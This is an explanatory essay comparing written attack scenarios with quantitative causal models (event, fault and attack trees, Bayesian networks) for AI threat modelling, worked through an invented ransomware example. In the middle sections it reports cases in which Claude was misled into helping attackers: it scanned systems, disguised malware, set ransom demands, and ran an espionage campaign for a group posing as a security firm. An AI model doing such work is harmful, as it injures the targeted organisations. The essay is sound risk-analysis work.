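# Written Scenarios and Quantitative Causal Models as Formats for AI Threat Models

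## What a threat model contains and the forms it can take

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, against what target, and with what result. Computer security specialists write threat models for networks and software. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now write them for their own products, to work out how somebody with bad intentions could use an AI model to break into computers or build a biological or chemical weapon. Some threat models are a page of prose about an imagined attack, some are diagrams, and a few are calculations of harm in dollars or deaths per year.

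Threat modelling is a branch of risk modelling. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "threat modelling" for cases in which an adversary intends the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction because some AI risks involve no clear attacker. For example, a system that distributes welfare payments unfairly because of biased training data harms people without anyone intending it.

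### Hazard, harm, actor and target

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) builds on the dictionary definition of a hazard as "a source of danger". In its example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on the Queen Elizabeth. With AI, the hazard is usually something a model can do, such as find flaws in software, and harm is the damage that people actually suffer. Most testing of AI models measures the hazard, and Touzet and colleagues complain that developers too often stop there. A score on a test of hacking skill is an input to an estimate of risk, but producing the estimate takes much more.

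A threat model links a hazard to a harm through an actor, a target, and a route from one to the other. For computer attacks, analysts often describe the actor with a five-level scale of "operational capacity", which runs from OC1, the efforts of hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The target is whoever suffers the harm, such as a bank, a hospital, or a power company.

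Many AI developers are vague about the threat actor. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says they should specify six attributes before running any test: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and time horizon. These details change what a test result means. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. The same statement about lone amateurs would be much more alarming, because there are far more of them.

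### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

People who study risk for a living have had trouble saying what it is. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, soon after its founding, set up a committee to define the word. The committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author define it in his own way. The definition that Kaplan himself had published with Garrick treats a request for "the risk" as three questions:

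1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, how bad are the consequences?

Kaplan's small illustration was a fire or explosion (what can happen), 0.01% (how likely), and $100,000 of damage with two injuries and some embarrassment (how bad). One such answer is a triplet of a scenario $s$, its probability $p$ and its damage $x$, and the risk is the whole set of them:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

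This keeps likelihood and damage separate. Risk is also often defined as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequences, as TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* notes. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $1 million, but few people responsible for public safety would treat them alike.

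They also had to define probability. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give belief a scale, they imagined a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Under this definition, an analyst can put a probability on an attack that nobody has attempted. Much of the disagreement about threat models is about whether such a number is worth anything.

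Any threat model is open to the objection that it may omit scenarios its analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic who raised this objection to an early study of nuclear reactor accidents. They granted the point and added an "other" category to the list of scenarios, with its own probability. The objection applies to written scenarios as well as quantitative models.

### One attack as a story

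Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key needed to read them. A hypothetical attack might go as follows.

> A criminal group of a dozen people targets a firm with forty employees that sells kitchen fittings. One night the group gets into a computer on the firm's network. The account it controls has few privileges, so the group spends two days gaining administrator privileges. It then spreads through the network to the machines that hold the orders, invoices and payroll. Early on Monday it encrypts the files on all of them. The staff arrive to find a demand for $200,000. The firm ships nothing for two weeks, loses two large customers, and pays the ransom.

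Anyone who reads this story knows in some detail what can happen and in what order. They know the damage in one case, which may or may not be typical, and almost nothing about likelihood. They don't know how many such groups exist, how many firms each group tries in a year, or how often an attempt gets stuck at the account that can do very little. The story is equally consistent with one small firm in fifty suffering this every year and with one in fifty thousand. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick defined a hazard as a set of scenarios with their damages but without their probabilities, so in their terms the story describes a hazard and not yet a risk.

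The story also contains no AI. Baseline risk is the risk that analysts estimate for such a world, where attackers gain nothing significant from AI. Uplift is the change in that risk, or in one of the quantities that determine it, that comes from attackers' access to an AI system. (Policy documents often use "marginal risk" for nearly the same idea.) *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts uplift into several types. With efficacy uplift, the kitchen-fittings gang might succeed in a larger share of its attempts. With volume uplift, it might attack forty firms a year instead of ten. With target uplift, it might attack a large, well-defended company that it would previously have left alone. The report includes a similar scenario, worked out in detail, in which an OC3 group attacks a small enterprise, and pairs it with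 the same attack on a large one.

Because there are no statistics on attacks with AI models that do not exist yet, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from specialists. In the version that Murray and colleagues used, each specialist makes estimates alone, discusses them with the group, and revises them, and the analysts then combine the revised figures. For every quantity, the specialist gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in the range. In a typical question, the specialist assumes that a certain coding task is the hardest that an AI model can solve, and estimates the probability that a crime group with full access to that model could develop a given kind of malicious software.

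### Five formats, from story to formula

The ransomware attack can take at least five forms. In order of increasing structure they are:

- A story narrates one attack from beginning to end and gives no probabilities.
- A list of stages keeps only the steps (get in, gain privileges, spread, encrypt), often under names from a standard catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts what attackers try to achieve into 14 "tactics".
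- A tree adds branches, either forward from the gang's first attempt through success or failure at each later stage (an event tree), or back from the encrypted files to the combinations of steps that could have produced them (a fault tree, or an attack tree when the end point is an attacker's goal).
- A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, such as the gang's skill and the quality of the firm's defences, in which each variable has a probability distribution conditional on the variables that point to it.
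- A parameterized formula boils the attack down to a few risk factors and multiplies them: number of gangs, attempts per gang per year, probability that an attempt succeeds, and loss per success, which together give an expected loss per year.

This order ranks the forms by how structured they are, not by how good they are. An analyst can draw a tree without assigning any numbers to it, and a formula with four factors may leave out most of what made the story plausible.

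Hybrids of the two formats are common, and the quantitative work on AI is itself hybrid. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts by combining types of actor, target and attack, which for computer crime yields 560 possible combinations, too many to model in detail. The cyber report narrows these to nine using rules that are matters of judgement. It keeps attacks that have been frequent in the past, drops unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists against power grids, keeps only scenarios in which AI should help appreciably, and removes near-duplicates. The analysts add the stages, the network and the formula only after this selection, so the calculation carries over any mistakes in it and leaves out any scenario they dropped, however careful the later arithmetic is.

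Other mixtures quantify different parts of the threat model. The methodology paper describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who split representative attacks into stages and asked experts which stages use at least a tenth of the attacker's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources those stages require. This threat model mainly quantifies the resources an attacker needs, and the likelihood of the attack is secondary.

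### Why the format matters for decisions about AI

Most large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The commitments take an if-then form. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a weapon, then the developer will add security measures, restrictions on use and monitoring. Each commitment rests on a threat model, whether or not anybody wrote it down. In this example, somebody had to decide that novices were the actors to worry about and that they lacked this kind of help.

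The last step is to withhold the model. According to a survey of developers' frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Meta's framework has one tier at which the company does not release a model and a higher one at which it stops development. Zhang notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release over concerns about cyberattacks. The decision is hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After release, the developer can neither monitor their use nor take them back, so it has to learn what it can about the danger beforehand.

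Past experience provides limited evidence for threat models. Criminals have already used AI in real computer attacks, but Murray and colleagues find too little data on harm traceable to AI to check a risk model against it. For biological weapons, the evidence is mostly the lack of attacks in recent years, which sets an upper limit on estimates but supports few other conclusions.

Developers' risk thresholds call for different threat model formats. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, for instance automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and a tester can check that with a good list of attack stages. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which has to be calculated. The same model could therefore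 cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in the February 2026 version of its policy. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Yet developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike practice in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

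### Four views on the right format

Some practitioners prefer written scenarios because a tester can try to reproduce a concrete attack and a minister can understand it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, in which the company writes threat scenarios and sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of them.

Others want numerical estimates, as the nuclear industry eventually did. Murray and colleagues are the main advocates of this approach for AI. Their best argument is that errors are much easier to detect in a numerical forecast than in a forecast that damages will rise "significantly". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and next year's losses are flat, anyone can see that something is wrong with it. They acknowledge that the work is at an early stage, and in the cyber report they advise against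 basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

A third approach is to map the structure of a risk without assigning precise probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* draws each risk as a flowchart from hazard to harm, with no probabilities on the arrows. The British government's National Risk Register goes a little further and sorts threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks into broad bands of likelihood and impact.

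The remaining view is that probabilities for such events should not be trusted in any form. One reason is that attackers learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, give the example of an attacker whose first hundred phishing messages fail and who uses those failures to design the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give numbers more weight than the evidence deserves, especially when the numbers look precise. Sceptics take these points further and reject even coarse bands, because a band marked "unlikely" is still a claim about probability.

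## The case for written attack scenarios

Military strategists and oil companies wrote scenarios decades before anyone wrote them about AI. The best-known early author was Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, he became famous for *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960 and left to co-found the Hudson Institute before publishing *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962. Nobody had any data on a war between two nuclear powers, so Kahn made up stories about how one might start, spread and end.

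Kahn's defence of the practice appears in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. He argued that an analyst who stays abstract tends to skip the details altogether, because no particular set seems worth choosing. Writing out even a few arbitrary cases forces the analyst to deal with them. Scenarios can also stand in for real case histories when there are too few. Critics objected that such stories could be so far from reality as to mislead people dangerously. Kahn replied that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that people should criticise a bad scenario rather than the method. He also advised against writing only the most probable stories, since history is full of events that most observers would have found implausible.

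This reply leaves it unclear what would count against writing scenarios, since a wrong one is not a failure and an unrealistic one is still useful. Pierre Wack, who directed scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981, judged scenarios more strictly, by whether managers acted differently afterwards.

By that test his first attempts failed, as Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) recounts. His team gave Shell's top management four internally consistent futures that covered a wide range of oil prices and growth rates. The managers had no idea what to do with them. Wack decided that the planners had merely combined obvious uncertainties, and in September 1972 they came back with two rival families of stories. In the A family, an oil supply crisis arrived in 1975. In the B family, the world somehow had enough oil, and the planners spelled out what that would take. One B story needed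 three miracles:

- oil companies would make very large finds in every oil province at once;
- producing countries would happily drain their reserves for the benefit of their customers;
- no war or accident would disturb a market with no spare capacity.

Managers who had been planning for business as usual could now see their assumptions. But Wack estimated that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. He concluded that scenarios should aim to change managers' mental models of the world, and his team redesigned the next set to do that. The oil embargo came in October 1973, well before the date in the A family of scenarios. Harvard Business Review (2013) also holds that Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

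The Shell case is good evidence that a story can change how executives think, but Wack was describing his own work, at a company where the crisis in the story actually happened. Most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them, according to strategy+business. Shell's stories also contained many numbers. The planners worked out oil volumes and prices for both families of scenarios, and Shell's exploration staff estimated that each oil province had a 30% chance of yielding the finds the miracle story required, but that there was only a very small chance that all of them would.

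### How to build a scenario

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a company first write down its assumptions, such as what tools and skills an attack requires. The company then picks the most severe outcomes it can think of. It can look for them in past disasters, such as the Morris Worm of 1988, or hold workshops with AI researchers and security specialists. After that, it writes detailed scenarios, each with a specified actor.

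To write a scenario like the ransomware attack on the kitchen-fittings firm, the author first chooses an actor, a motive, resources and a target. These choices constrain one another, and the motive also determines much of what happens later. A gang that wants money needs a victim who can pay and who would lose more by refusing. A spy who wants to read a company's mail for years would never lock its files, because that would reveal the break-in.

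Next the author writes the sequence and asks at each step what could stop it. Specialists then look for flaws in the draft. Someone who restores damaged networks would immediately ask about backups. If the firm keeps recent copies that the gang can't reach, it loses perhaps two days instead of two weeks and has little reason to pay. The author must then either explain why the backups didn't help or give the gang another way to pressure the firm.

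The last step is to write rival versions, including one in which the attack fails. Wack's B family is a good model for this. The writer assumes that the firm is unharmed and lists everything that would have to be true. The original story looks more believable if the list includes something unlikely, such as a member of staff reading security alerts at three in the morning, and looks weak if a routine software update would be enough to stop the attack.

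### What a story can include before anyone has a variable for it

The best argument for written scenarios is that they can describe a kind of attack that quantitative models don't yet have a parameter for. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of how people might abuse AI, contains several invented examples. In one, criminals release ransomware called WannaLaugh, which uses AI to find new flaws in software and infects hundreds of millions of devices. Technology companies respond with a countermeasure that scans for infected machines and breaks into them to remove the malware. It permanently disables millions more devices, and heating and lighting systems fail around the world.

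The defenders cause much of the harm in this story, and the formula for expected ransomware losses has no obvious place for it. An analyst could add a term for damage done by countermeasures, but only after someone has thought of that damage, and writing a story is a good way to think of it.

Real attacks contain surprises of this kind too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points and helped the attacker break in. When early attempts to hide the attack tools from antivirus software failed, it suggested other ways to disguise them. The attacker then stole data and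 threatened to publish it, without encrypting anything. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. It also drew up fallback plans, such as selling the data or extorting the individuals named in it.

An analyst who started from the usual ransomware factors would probably have missed the AI model that reads the victim's accounts and sets the ransom. Now that the case is public, the analyst can add that use of AI as a variable. The case also shows how variables can change together, since an AI agent that carries out most of the attack lets one person attack more organisations and may also raise the payment from each. Wack made a similar point about business, according to a summary by Futurescreening (2015) of research on his private papers. He held that changing one variable while keeping the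 rest fixed isn't scenario planning, because in the real world no variable changes alone.

Stories also include details that suggest a remedy. In another of the 2018 examples, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb follows a ministry's own robots into the building and kills the finance minister. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam, but the buyer had paid cash and they can trace it no further. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for Malicious AI* (2018) points out that this story supports registering robots. Readers can see how the cash sale stopped the investigators without knowing the probability of a robot assassination, although a government would want some idea of that probability before making every buyer register.

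### Imagined attacks and recorded attacks

Invented scenarios are easy to confuse with reports of real events, especially when both describe an attack in the same confident detail. The stories in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) are invented, and the paper presents them as illustrations of plausible uses, not as definitive forecasts or a complete list. When it was published, its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

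Some of their ideas have since turned up in practice. They suggested that criminals would use machine learning to estimate a victim's wealth and willingness to pay, which is close to what GTG-2002 did with Claude seven years later. This is only modest evidence of foresight, because the survey lists dozens of possible abuses and some were bound to come true. But it shows that writers without attack data could describe a real technique years in advance.

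Meta also uses imagined threat scenarios, but in a more official role. Its *Frontier AI Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could lead to each, and then identifies the capabilities an AI model would need. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the three cyber outcomes in a table. In the first, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help and holds the company to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets. To do this, the system would need to solve complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. Testers therefore have a specific capability to test, and they can trace it back to a harm that people outside the company understand. Meta has kept this structure in the framework's second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

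These scenarios have little detail as stories. The first reads like a plot summary, with a list of techniques but no particular attacker, victim or defender.

Anthropic's two cases from 2025 are records of real events. The second, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), concerns GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group posed to Claude as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, against about 30 targets, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into only a few of them, according to Qasim (2025) in *AI misuse fears grow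 after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

That last detail matters because it suggests a failure rate, which invented stories rarely do. If "a small number" out of 30 means three or four, this group failed about nine times out of ten, even with a capable AI model doing most of the work. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to other groups, but it is more information than the kitchen-fittings story provides.

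Records also have gaps. Anthropic can describe only the attackers it caught misusing its model, and in the extortion case it doesn't report how many victims paid. But the collection is growing. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, has an entry for the GTG-1002 report (2025) that links to a September 2026 report in which Anthropic covers more than thirty labelled groups.

### The ransomware story, line by line

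A reader of the kitchen-fittings story has to supply a good deal that isn't in it.

| Line of the story | What the reader has to fill in |
|---|---|
| A group of a dozen people targets a firm with forty employees | How many such groups exist, how many firms each one tries, and why it picked this firm |
| One night the group gets into a computer | How many earlier attempts failed, and what the group would have tried if this way in had been closed |
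| It spends two days gaining administrator privileges | Whether anyone was watching the network, and how often a group gets stuck here |
| It spreads to the machines that hold the orders, invoices and payroll | That a single break-in can reach all of them |
| It encrypts the files | That the firm has no usable backups |
| The firm ships nothing for two weeks, loses two customers and pays | Whether this is a typical result or an unusually bad one |

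The first two rows can change the risk enormously. Suppose one reader imagines 20 groups that each attack 10 firms a year and succeed once in 50 attempts, which makes four successful attacks a year. Another imagines 500 groups that each attack 100 firms a year and succeed once in ten attempts, which makes 5,000. Both readers can find the story entirely believable and have no reason to notice that they disagree.

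The defender hardly appears until Monday morning. The author may well have asked at every step what could stop the gang, but in the finished story nothing does. Readers never see the versions in which a bank blocks the payment or an employee reports something odd. A set of rival versions partly fixes this, if people read them. Detail makes the problem worse, because people tend to find a more detailed story more likely, even though every added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

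Whether a safeguard prevents an attack depends on other routes that the story doesn't mention. Suppose the gang gets its administrator privileges with help from an AI model. A developer who blocks that help appears to prevent the attack as written, but the gang might instead buy a stolen administrator password from another criminal.

The hardest thing to tell from a story is what the same group could have done without AI. Suppose one line is changed so that an AI model helps the gang gain administrator privileges in two hours instead of two days. How much this adds to the danger depends on whether anyone is watching the network, but the line reads the same and sounds just as alarming either way. If nobody is watching, the kitchen-fittings firm is no worse off, and the gang only gains more time for other victims. If a contractor checks the firm's alerts every morning, the extra speed determines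 whether the attack succeeds.

Real cases leave the same question open. Jackson and colleagues describe the GTG-2002 attacker as a criminal "with limited technical skills". Anthropic did not rate the attacker's skill in its account of the case, but it reported that the attacker gave Claude a file of preferred attack methods, which suggests the attacker may not have been a beginner. AI may have made a novice capable of attacking 17 organisations, as Jackson and colleagues' description implies, or it may only have saved an expert some time.

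### Vague words and the purpose of a story

Critics of written scenarios object most to the words that connect a scenario to a decision. Jackson and colleagues complain that developers use terms such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them. Two executives might agree that a new model would give ransomware gangs "significant" help, even though one expects 5% more victims and the other expects ten times as many. They would sign the same document, but if someone asked for their numbers, they would disagree about whether to release the model. Touzet and colleagues say this is why scenarios without estimates "cannot support real decision-making trade-offs".

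Defenders reply that a scenario is meant to open an inquiry, and that critics judge it by the wrong standard. Kahn thought that even an unrealistic scenario could help a discussion, if only because somebody would then have to explain what was unrealistic about it. Wack accepted that managers couldn't act on his first, exploratory scenarios at Shell, because his team needed them to understand the oil market well enough to write the later ones. On this view, a scenario is useful if discussing it shows two executives that they mean different things by "significant".

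This is a good answer for the 2018 stories, which were meant to get people thinking about attacks that hadn't happened yet. It is much weaker for a scenario that a company uses to decide whether to release a model. One condition in Meta's first cyber scenario is that the attack costs "significantly less" than hiring criminals on the black market. Before the company applies that test, somebody must have settled what the black-market price is and how far below it counts. Meta could fix this by stating a price, without estimating any probabilities. Its second cyber scenario already gives a figure, a month or more, for how long human expert teams would take to find the software flaws it covers. A price in the first scenario would let an outsider check whether a model had met the condition, though not how many gangs would use the model.

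## How trees and Bayesian networks turn a story into a calculation

Readers of the ransomware story had to guess how many gangs there are, how often they attack and how often they fail. An analyst who wants an annual loss has to write those guesses down. Suppose that 100 groups each attack 20 small firms a year, that a successful attack costs the victim $250,000, and that every attack goes through four steps with these chances of success:

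- getting into a computer on the firm's network: 0.5
- gaining administrator privileges: 0.4
- spreading to the machines that matter: 0.5
- encrypting the files: 0.8

These figures are invented, as are all the later ones about ransomware gangs and their victims. A real gang would probably get into fewer than half the firms it tried. The four probabilities multiply to 0.08, so 2,000 attempts a year produce 160 successful attacks and a loss of $40 million. Analysts draw trees and networks to help them decide what to multiply and notice when multiplying gives the wrong answer, both of which are harder than the multiplication itself.

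### Event trees

An event tree for this attack branches into success and failure at each of the four steps. A failure at any step ends the attack, so the tree has five endings.

| How the attempt ends | Probability | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| The gang never gets in | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| It gets in but gains no administrator privileges | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 600 |
| It gains privileges but can't spread | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 200 |
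| It spreads but can't encrypt the files | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 40 |
| It encrypts the files | 0.08 | 160 |

The probabilities of the endings have to add up to 1, which is a useful check. Each ending also needs its own loss figure, whereas the formula allowed only one. In 840 attempts a year, the gang gets in but then gets stuck. If the firm spends $10,000 cleaning up after each of these, the annual loss rises by $8.4 million, or about a fifth. An analyst who used the formula without drawing the tree would have set that cost at zero without noticing.

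Engineers usually draw event trees from the defender's side. Touzet and colleagues describe them as a way to follow an accident through the success or failure of each safety function meant to limit it. For the kitchen-fittings firm, the forks might be whether a filter catches the email, whether anybody reads the alerts, and whether the backups work. Somebody then has to estimate how well each defence performs.

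### Fault trees, AND gates and OR gates

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted outcome (the "top event") to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide prepared for NASA, tells analysts to look only for the immediate cause at each stage, which is known as the "Think Small" Rule. Suppose the top event is that the kitchen-fittings firm can't use its files on Monday morning. The immediate cause is that the gang has encrypted the working copies and the firm has no usable backup. An analyst who jumps straight to "an employee opened a bad email" will miss the backups. The four steps above also leave them out, so the estimate of $40 million is too high unless the 0.8 for encryption already allows for firms that can restore their files.

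Since the firm loses its files only if both things happen, they meet at an AND gate. If they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. Suppose a gang can get in with a deceptive email, which works with probability 0.375, or through a server with an unrepaired flaw, which works with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

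$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B) = 0.375 + 0.2 - 0.075 = 0.5$$

The subtraction is needed because attempts in which both routes work would otherwise count twice.

The 0.5 probability of getting in may cover two routes, the email and the server. If every firm repairs its server, the probability drops to 0.375 and the annual loss to $30 million. The fault tree makes this easy to foresee because it shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event. This tree has two, one through the email and one through the server. Both include the spreading step, so a defence against spreading works whichever way the gang got in.

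The OR formula also assumes that the gang tries both routes. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE rule for attackers who have time for only one. A gang that always chose the email would get in with probability 0.375, and the annual loss would again be $30 million, even though no firm had repaired anything. Replacing the OR gate with a CHOICE gate changes the answer by $10 million, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which gate the analyst used.

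Another of the handbook's rules, the "No Miracles Rule", is useful for anyone who has just read a vivid attack story. The analyst may not stop a sequence with a lucky and unexpected failure, such as a crash in the gang's software. If a defence would normally block the sequence, the tree must show how that defence fails. The author of the kitchen-fittings story could leave out the firm's antivirus software, but an analyst who knows that the firm has it must add a branch showing how it fails.

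### Attack trees

*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of attack trees and similar diagrams, credits the first "threat tree" to Weiss. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) introduced the term "attack tree", which security specialists now use for a fault tree with an attacker's goal at the top. In his example, burglars can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting it open, learning the combination, or installing it badly so that they can open it later. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop. That step has an AND node beneath it because the burglars must both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers.

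Schneier mostly labels attack trees with values such as whether a step is possible, whether it needs special equipment, and what it costs, though the values can also be probabilities. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. In one version of the safe tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the safe's owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the burglars can hire thugs to threaten that person instead.

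The main difference between attacks and accidents is that attackers look for another route when one is blocked. A burglar chooses how to break in, whereas nobody chooses how a pump fails. An attack tree is therefore incomplete without a description of who is attacking. Schneier points out that bored graduate students probably won't resort to bribery, while terrorists may be willing to die.

A tree can be informative before anyone adds numbers to it. Schneier drew one for PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about the length of their encryption keys. The tree showed many ways to read someone's email that were easier than breaking the encryption, such as recording what they type, so longer keys would hardly help. He admits that whoever draws a tree may forget an attack, so he suggests having someone else add to it and repeating this, possibly for months.

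Murray and colleagues considered attack trees for their work on AI but decided against them. They would have had to draw a tree for one specific computer network and treat it as typical of thousands. They had little data at that level of detail, and the tree might have needed more estimates than they could collect from specialists. They used a list of attack stages instead, which is easier to fill in but shows fewer alternative routes.

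### When the steps share a cause

The calculation of $40 million treats the steps as independent. Getting in and spreading each have a probability of 0.5, so it multiplies them to get a 0.25 chance of both. That is correct only if success at getting into a firm gives no information about whether the gang can spread through it.

Suppose instead that half the firms are weakly defended and half are well defended. At a weak firm, a gang gets in with probability 0.9 and, once it has privileges, spreads with probability 0.9. At a strong firm, both probabilities are 0.1. Averaged over all firms, each step still succeeds half the time. But the chance that both succeed is 0.81 at a weak firm and 0.01 at a strong one, so the average is 0.41. The number of successful attacks rises from 160 to about 262 a year, and the annual loss rises from $40 million to $65.6 million. Two specialists could each give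 the correct average of 0.5, and multiplying their estimates would still understate the annual loss by $25.6 million.

Dependence can also lower the risk. If half the firms spend their whole budget on keeping gangs out and the other half spend it on containing gangs that get in, a gang attacking any firm has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at one step and a 0.1 chance at the other. The average for each step is still 0.5, but the chance of succeeding at both is only 0.09, and the annual loss is $14.4 million. The same probabilities for the four steps are therefore consistent with losses of $14.4 million, $40 million and $65.6 million.

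An analyst can avoid the error by asking specialists a more careful question. The probability that two steps both succeed always equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first has succeeded:

$$P(\text{in and spread}) = P(\text{in}) \times P(\text{spread} \mid \text{in}) = 0.5 \times 0.82 = 0.41$$

A specialist asked how often a gang can spread through a small firm's network may think of the average firm and answer 0.5. Asked about firms where a gang has already got in, the same specialist should answer 0.82. Murray and colleagues ask for conditional estimates like the second, but each is conditional only on success at the previous stage. This is safe if a gang can't reach a stage without passing all the earlier ones, but less safe when the stages in the calculation don't follow the order of the attack, which their method allows.

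A shared cause can distort an estimate far more under an AND gate. Say a firm keeps three backups, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being unusable. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the gang finds a single password that opens all three, the chance of losing them all is about a thousand times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that ignoring it can lead to a serious underestimate. Their examples include check valves that a crew installed backwards and nobody tested.

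### The same attack as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network includes the shared cause in the diagram. Analysts call its variables nodes and its arrows edges. For the ransomware attack, the analyst adds a node for the quality of the firm's defence and draws arrows from it to "gang can get in" and "gang can spread", which makes defence the parent of both. Defence has no parents, so it is a root node and needs only a probability for each state, 0.5 for weak and 0.5 for strong. The other two nodes each need a conditional probability table, with one row for each state of the parent.

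| Quality of defence | Gang can get in | Gang can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Gaining privileges and encrypting the files keep their fixed probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8. A last node, "attack succeeds", has all four steps as parents. Its table has 16 rows, with a probability of 1 in the row where every step succeeds and 0 in the other 15. The network gives the same annual loss as before, $65.6 million.

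The network can also do something that the formula can't, which is to revise its probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose a gang has just got into a firm, and nobody knows how good the firm's defences are. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 are on weak firms, where 450 get in, and 500 are on strong firms, where 50 get in. So 450 of the 500 break-ins are at weak firms, and the probability that this firm is weak has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

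$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{in}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

The chance that the gang can spread is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the gang had failed to get in, the probability that the firm was weak would have fallen to 0.1.

We can also reason from effects back to causes. Of the 262 or so firms that lose their files in a year, about 259 are weak. This can mislead people who collect data, because incident reports mostly come from firms where a gang got in. An analyst who used those reports to estimate how easily gangs spread would get 82%, and might wrongly apply that figure to all small firms.

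### Observing a break-in and causing one

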